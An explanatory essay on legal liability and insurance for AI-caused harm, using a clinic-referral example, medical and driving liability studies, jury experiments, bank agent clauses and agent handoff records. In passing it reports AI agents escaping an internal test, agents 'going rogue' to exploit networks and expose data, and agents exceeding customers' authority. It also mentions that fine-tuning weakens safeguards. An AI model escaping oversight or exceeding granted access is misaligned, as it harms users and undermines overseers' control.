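For years, ordinary business insurance covered many AI losses because the policies didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the cover for hacking that insurers began to exclude about twenty years ago (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, and the third applies to policies covering products and completed work. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) withdraws cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions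 for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". A language model that answers "urgent" or "routine" might well meet this definition.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) sets out an exclusion with the same opening for insurers at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. It excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, so an airline with such a policy would have to pay a customer like Jake Moffatt out of its own funds. It also excludes claims that a company failed to notice someone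 else's use of AI.

If the clinic's policy had a similar exclusion, the insurer might not have to pay a patient who proved that the software made the mistake. The patient's lawyer would then prefer to blame the nurse, although "arising out of" may be broad enough to exclude that claim too. But the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and EconoFact points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved.

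Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that he did not know how many already had. He argues that without the exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hesitate because their customers use AI everywhere.

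Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE, for example, treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a gap in coverage. A company might let an agent into its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. Because the agent had permission to be there, a policy that requires unauthorised access may not pay. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for problems like false output and models that perform worse than expected.

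Whether insurance improves safety depends on what insurers can observe, and at present they see very little. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members, mostly underwriters, on 65 AI loss scenarios and received 144 responses. Only four scenarios received enough responses to analyse. Many respondents found the questions hard because they often did not know whether a customer was using AI, and they had almost no claims to learn from. Even so, only 18% of responses rated customers' precautions as inadequate, so respondents seem to have been confident without much evidence.

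Better questions from insurers would help. Hopkins suggests asking applicants who will check the AI's output, what qualifications those people have and what training they will receive. An insurer could also ask the clinic how much time the nurse has for each referral, and charge more if the answer is 72 seconds than if it is 600.

Insurers also worry that many claims will arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same software and each has a 1% chance per year of a €1,000,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay €10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if a single flaw causes all the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €1 billion in about one year in 100. It must then be able to find fifty times as much money, even though the average is the same.

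Companies that make AI models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public in October 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A law requiring full insurance against catastrophes might therefore amount to a ban, at least until governments agreed to share the risk.

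### Does the threat of a lawsuit change what people do?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine and is fairly discouraging for supporters of liability. For many years, American service members treated in military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, but their families could. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups, including when base closures moved patients to civilian hospitals. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and their outcomes were no worse. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have made doctors spend more without making patients safer. In a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no link between the risk of malpractice claims and the quality of care.

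One exception is a study by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black of five states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. It found that preventable injuries in those states' hospitals rose compared with states that had not changed their laws. A profession can also learn from claims what it needs to fix. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began to study old malpractice files and found many deaths in which nobody had noticed in time that the patient was not getting enough oxygen. They adopted stricter monitoring, and deaths fell, though equipment was improving anyway.

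The evidence from drivers is mixed. Many American states introduced "no-fault" insurance, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and drivers are less able to sue each other. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the reduction in liability had increased road deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, which supports Shavell's warning that insurance can make people less careful. But a 2001 study by David Loughran of RAND, an American research institute, found no effect of no-fault insurance on accidents.

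Product liability can make users less careful, too. In 1994 Congress protected the makers of small aircraft from most claims over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated in 2007 that American limits on liability had prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths in two decades. They compared states that differed in many other ways, so their estimate is less convincing than the aircraft study.

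Liability can also drive suppliers away. In the early 1990s, makers of plastics used in medical implants faced many lawsuits over jaw and breast implants. Several large suppliers, which earned little from implants, left the market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices. An AI developer could likewise stop supplying a hospital if it earned a few euros from the hospital's use of its model but risked a claim for millions.

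These results apply only partly to AI. Doctors' insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. A large developer has more to lose than a doctor, and one correction improves every copy of its system, so liability could change its conduct more. Deployers are more like the pilots. A clinic that knew the software company would pay for every mistake would have less reason to slow its nurses down. The Texas evidence is probably the most useful for AI policy, because it suggests that ensuring that companies can pay affects their behaviour even when the rules on fault stay the same.

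### AI companies that changed their products

Most of the direct evidence that liability makes AI companies act more safely is that some announced safety measures around the time they were sued. Character Technologies announced new safety measures when Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. More families sued, and in November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week later and released them in September.

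The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes. But reporters, senators and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing the same companies at the time, and California was about to pass a law on companion chatbots. Nobody has separated the effect of possible damages from that of bad publicity. It is also unclear how much safer the changes made young users.

Tesla's case suggests that a regulator can sometimes act sooner than the courts. In December 2023, after the federal road safety agency investigated Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. According to ARI, no American jury had found a carmaker liable for an Autopilot crash until the Benavides verdict in August 2025. The recall was not a complete success, since the agency opened a second investigation in 2024 after further crashes.

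### Rules set in advance

Shavell argued in a 1984 article that liability works better than safety rules when companies know more than regulators about their risks and the possible precautions, because it leaves the choice of precaution to them. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers fit both descriptions, because they know far more than any government about their models but could not pay for a catastrophe, and many of their victims will never sue.

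That is the main reason many writers want both regulation and liability. A regulator can require tests before release, and liability can give the developer a reason to look for dangers that the tests miss. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson added another reason in 1990. Companies that are unsure how much care a court will expect may take too little or too much, and a clear minimum standard can partly correct this. The benefit of having both disappears if passing the official tests gives a company immunity from lawsuits.

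Regulation and lawsuits can also provide evidence for each other. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Where such reports become public, they can show what a company knew. Lawsuits sometimes uncover what regulators have missed. After Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010, an engineer working for her family's lawyer discovered that General Motors had quietly changed the design of a faulty ignition switch. Federal regulators had received complaints about the cars for years. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 and set up a compensation fund, which accepted claims for 124 deaths.

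The standard objection to liability is that it comes too late for the worst harms, since nobody can compensate the dead and no court would hear the case after a disaster that destroyed the legal system. The threat of liability could still deter developers beforehand, because premiums or punitive damages could make large risks expensive. But this works only if developers, insurers or judges take those risks seriously before anything has happened. A developer convinced that its model is safe will ignore the threat, and a developer that expects to go bankrupt in a €10 billion accident has no more to fear from liability for a €100 billion one.

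Preventing harms on that scale therefore depends mostly on rules that apply before release, such as independent testing and the power to stop a launch. Those rules would also have to cover internal tests, like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

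## How should a loss be divided among developer, deployer and user?

Safety rules will not prevent every missed referral, and several parties will often have contributed to those that still happen. Somebody then has to decide how much each party pays, and even in medicine there is no agreement about this. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors and AI, mentions a study in Oman that suggested sharing liability between doctors and manufacturers, and an international survey that put the main responsibility on doctors.

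### Five tests

Guido Calabresi would put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose the clinic handles 100,000 referrals a year. Giving each one ten minutes instead of 72 seconds would cost about €590,000 a year in nurses' time. If the software company could correct the fault for €2 million, or €20,000 for each of the 100 clinics using the system, the company should pay. If instead the software misreads only this clinic's faded scans, and a €5,000 scanner would have solved the problem, the clinic should pay. Applying this test therefore requires knowing why the system made the mistake.

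A court could instead look at who controlled the feature that failed. The company controlled how the software sorted referrals, the clinic controlled the pace and the nurse controlled the approval. All of these failed, so the court would still have to decide which failure mattered most. Medical writers often use a version of this test based on how independently the tool works. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* assigns liability to the developer when people use an autonomous tool correctly, but to clinicians for mistakes made with an assistive tool, because they "are fully capable of independent assessment". According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts also hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. But a nurse with 72 seconds is not fully capable of independent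 assessment. The rule would also let a developer avoid liability by requiring human approval, however hasty.

Another test divides the loss in proportion to how much each party profits from the risk. If the clinic saves €500,000 a year after paying for the software, and the company earns €50,000 a year from the clinic, the clinic would bear ten elevenths of the loss, or about €909,000. The nurse, who earns the same wage either way, would pay nothing. That seems fair, but a start-up that lost money on every sale would also pay nothing, even if its dangerous software caused the loss.

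Courts also consider who could have foreseen the harm. The company knew its system's error rate, while the clinic and the nurse knew the pace but not the error rate. Courts should also consider what each of them should have known, because counting only actual knowledge would give companies a reason to stay ignorant. The clinic should have asked for the error rate, and the company should have asked how its customers would check the results.

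The last test is who can most easily insure against the loss. This is probably the clinic, unless its policy excludes AI. Used alone, though, the test could leave the loss with the patient, whose health insurance may pay for treatment faster than a lawsuit would. That would fund care well but give nobody a reason to slow the nurses down.

The tests disagree partly because they serve different aims. Insurance matters most for compensating the patient, and the ability to prevent harm cheaply matters most for avoiding the next accident. The law can pursue both aims by letting the patient collect from the clinic and then making the company reimburse the clinic for the company's share. None of the tests gives a strong reason to make the nurse pay much. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* distinguishes the liability of professionals, institutions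 and developers, and advises against a standard formula for dividing it because their involvement varies from case to case.

### Rules for sharing the loss

Under comparative fault, a court gives each party a percentage of the responsibility. If the patient had ignored a letter asking them to call if their symptoms got worse, the court might put 10% on the patient, who could then claim only €900,000. Many American states award nothing to a claimant who is more than half at fault, and a few award nothing to a claimant who was even slightly careless.

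Courts also need a rule for defendants who cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Florida generally uses this rule, which is why Tesla owed 33% of the compensation in the Benavides case. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable defendant. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a claim called contribution.

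Suppose a court finds the software company 50% responsible, the clinic 40% and the nurse 10%, and the company is bankrupt and pays nothing. Assume for now that the nurse has money and the clinic does not have to pay the nurse's share.

| Rule | Patient recovers | Clinic bears | Nurse bears | Who covers the company's €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | €500,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 | Patient |
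| Joint and several, with contribution limited to each party's own share | €1,000,000 | €900,000 | €100,000 | Clinic |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided between those who can pay | €1,000,000 | €800,000 | €200,000 | Clinic €400,000, nurse €100,000 |

In the last two rows, the patient would normally collect everything from the clinic. The clinic would then claim from the nurse and join the company's other creditors.

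In practice, the clinic would also be vicariously liable for the nurse's share. Under several liability, the patient would therefore get €500,000 from the clinic even if the nurse had no money. Under joint and several liability, the clinic would bear the full €1,000,000 unless it recovered something from the nurse, which it may have a right to do. In 1957 the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had injured his father at work had to reimburse his employer, whose insurers had brought the claim in its name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct. An overseer in a country without such an agreement has good reason to ask for protection in the employment contract.

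Many American states mix the rules. Texas normally makes a defendant pay the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible, so the patient would get €500,000 there. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses such as care costs and lost earnings, and several liability for pain and suffering. If €700,000 of the loss were care and earnings, the patient would get all of that plus half of the remaining €300,000, or €850,000. When the EU's new product liability directive makes two or more companies liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

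Critics object that joint and several liability can make a party with a small share of the fault pay for the whole loss. That would be harsh on a tiny supplier that was 2% responsible, and a legislature could exempt such suppliers. The objection is less convincing for the clinic. It chose the software company and could have checked its finances or required it to buy insurance, while the patient could do neither. A clinic that may have to cover its supplier's share also has a reason to choose a supplier that can pay.

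### How jurors assign blame

American juries often set these percentages, and they also decide whether a doctor was careless. To study how AI affects such judgments, researchers have given people short descriptions of invented cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose decision harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. An AI system recommends either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects its advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages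 were:

| | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor gave the standard dose** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **Doctor gave the unusual dose** | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the German doctors' views matter there. Those doctors gave an average rating of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 5.31 to one who rejected it. The differences are fairly small, but they contradict the common fear that following an AI system's advice exposes doctors to more lawsuits.

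Radiologists may be more likely to be held liable for missing a problem if AI found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants knew how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

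The same team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors each read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. Nearly 75% found the radiologist careless when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the warning. Having the clinic's nurse sort each referral before seeing the system's answer might therefore reduce the nurse's legal risk as well as automation bias.

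An overseer who wrongly overrules a system therefore faces more legal risk than one who approves its mistake. A nurse who feared a lawsuit would do best to agree with the software, and would then no longer serve as a check on it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have the same incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

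Experiments about car crashes suggest that jurors may also blame developers too little when a human was supposed to be watching. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed a human about as much as a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In one study, the machine's blame score was 75.56 out of 100 when it drove alone, but 59.50 when a human failed to correct the same mistake. The difference between human and machine disappeared in a study where the driver had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five.

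*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay alert enough to take over at once. Manufacturers can make this problem worse by "autonowashing", which *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as making a car seem more autonomous than it is, so that drivers trust it too much. If a jury blames only the driver for that misplaced trust, the manufacturer benefits from having exaggerated.

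Both the software and the nurse failed at the clinic, so a jury might make the same mistake there. If jurors moved ten percentage points of blame from the company to the nurse, the clinic, as the nurse's employer, would owe another €100,000 under several liability.

The evidence is mixed. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. The human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's role grew, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. An AI system cannot pay, so a real jury with similar views would have to assign the AI's share to one of the companies.

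Mock jurors also read only a few paragraphs, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. Still, the radiology results suggest that telling jurors how often the system is wrong would be a simple improvement. In the clinic case, jurors should also hear about the 72 seconds.

### Contracts that move the loss

Contracts can change who finally pays, whatever percentages a court sets. Suppose the software company is solvent this time, but its contract with the clinic caps its liability at a year's fees, or €90,000. The patient never signed that contract and can still sue the company for the full loss. But if the patient sues only the clinic, and the cap applies to contribution, the clinic will recover €90,000 from the company instead of €500,000.

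An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If the clinic has promised to indemnify the company for every decision a nurse approves, the company can pass its €500,000 share back to the clinic and has little financial reason to improve the software. Indemnities can also protect customers. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised, on certain conditions, to defend business customers if copyright owners sue them over the output of its Copilot assistant.

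Such terms are reasonable when both sides understand the risk and can bargain, because they can assign the risk to whoever controls it best. A small clinic that cannot see the error rate or change the standard contract does not meet those conditions.

Consumers have even less power over the terms. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was keeping outside AI agents out of customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). A week later, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had also warned on 13 October that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) broadly confirms this, but the clause predates the warning, since the agreement was last updated on 18 March.

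Under the agreement, customers who share their login details with an AI agent authorise everything it does and are responsible if it misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". The bank does not promise to screen the agent's transactions, so customers have to monitor it themselves. They must also keep proof if they withdraw permission. Either side can generally take a dispute to arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 60 days. The bank limits its liability as far as the law allows, but accepts that this does not remove any legal duty to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

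Ordinary agency law gives customers more protection. A supplier usually cannot enforce an order if it knows that the human buyer is exceeding their authority. JPMorgan, by contrast, reserves the right to treat an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own without investigating. It also blocks the agents it detects, so customers bear losses from the ones it misses. The bank can fairly argue that it did not choose the agent and can't inspect it. Customers also often break their bank's rules by giving an agent their password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that other large American banks adopted a similar position in November.

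Federal law may override part of JPMorgan's clause. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, consumers who quickly report an unauthorised transfer usually lose no more than $50, and they cannot waive this protection. But the protection does not cover a transfer if the consumer gave the login details to the "person" who made it and has not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rules define a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, though the company running it may be the relevant person. Customers have a good argument for recovering money if a thief stole the password from the agent, because they never gave the thief their login details. Their argument is weaker if the agent paid the wrong bill. The courts have not settled the question.

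New laws on AI would do little for these customers. The EU's product liability directive bars clauses that exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it does not cover lost money, as ActuIA points out. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, but JPMorgan is neither the developer nor the deployer of a customer's own agent. To void such clauses, a legislature would have to regulate the banks' terms directly.

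### Fine-tuned models and released weights

A loss is harder to divide when several parties have shaped the system, for example by fine-tuning it (training a finished model further, usually on a customer's own data). Suppose the clinic fine-tunes the software on its past referrals, and the software learns to treat one busy surgery's letters as routine.

A court could investigate the cause by having the decision rerun, which it could never do with a human employee. If someone has kept both the original model and the clinic's fine-tuned version, an expert can run the patient's referral through each of them 100 times. If the original marks it as routine twice and the fine-tuned version does so 60 times, the clinic's fine-tuning probably caused the mistake. If the original makes the mistake 30 times and the fine-tuned version still makes it 60 times, the company and the clinic each added about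 half of the risk.

These counts measure causation, not fault. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chatbot even on harmless data could weaken its safeguards. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore expect this and warn its customers.

The developer of an open-weight model can test it and add safeguards before release, but has almost no control over it afterwards. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about criminals who allegedly used three open-source AI agents to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. In a case like this, a court might assign 90% of the responsibility to the criminals and 10% to a shop with weak security. If nobody could find the criminals, the shop's customers could recover a tenth of their losses from the shop under several liability, or all of their losses under joint and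 several liability.

It would be harder to make the agents' developers contribute. A claimant would have to identify a safeguard that would have stopped the crime, and criminals can often remove safeguards from software they can edit. The claim would be stronger if the developer had found in its own tests that the software could break into shops and then released it anyway.

### Third-party tools and agents that hire other agents

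AI systems also rely on other companies' tools. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* considers a hospital that uses a developer's system alongside another vendor's tools. If patients' data leaks, the cause might be the hospital's poor supervision or a flaw in the developer's product, and Chinese law does not clearly divide the liability.

Something similar could happen at the clinic if the software sends foreign-language letters to another firm's translation tool and the tool leaves out the word "sudden" in a description of vision loss. The mistake would be the translation firm's, but the software company chose the tool and could have tested it on medical letters. The patient should not have to work out each company's share of the blame before anyone pays.

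Misunderstandings become more likely as AI agents pass a task along a chain. If each handoff preserves an instruction correctly 98% of the time, the instruction has about a 67% chance of surviving 20 handoffs. When one company runs all the agents, the loss doesn't need to be divided among companies. When the clinic's agent hires another company's agent, which hires a third, a sensible default would be that the clinic compensates the patient and then claims contribution from the other companies, because the clinic started the chain and can refuse to deal with companies that keep no records. This default would be too harsh on a consumer who starts a chain, such as the Australian who only wanted a place in a fitness class. In that case, it would be better for the company that supplied the first agent to pay the compensation and then claim contribution.

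Contribution depends on good records. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", which follows a decision from the original data to its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. A court dealing with the clinic would need at least these records:

| What the court needs to know | Record |
|---|---|
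| Which system made the decision | A saved copy of the exact version and its settings |
| What information it had | The original letter and everything other tools returned |
| What people had told it to do | Instructions, permissions and any later changes |
| Who passed the task to whom | The company responsible for each agent, and the time of each handoff |
| Whether the nurse could have caught the mistake | Time spent, warnings shown and the nurse's own first decision |

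An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weaker evidence than records, since it may not describe how the model reached the decision. But one company's records are not enough, because the mistake may have happened at a handoff to another company. If a company's entry is missing from the records, a court could presume that the mistake happened at that company and let it prove otherwise.
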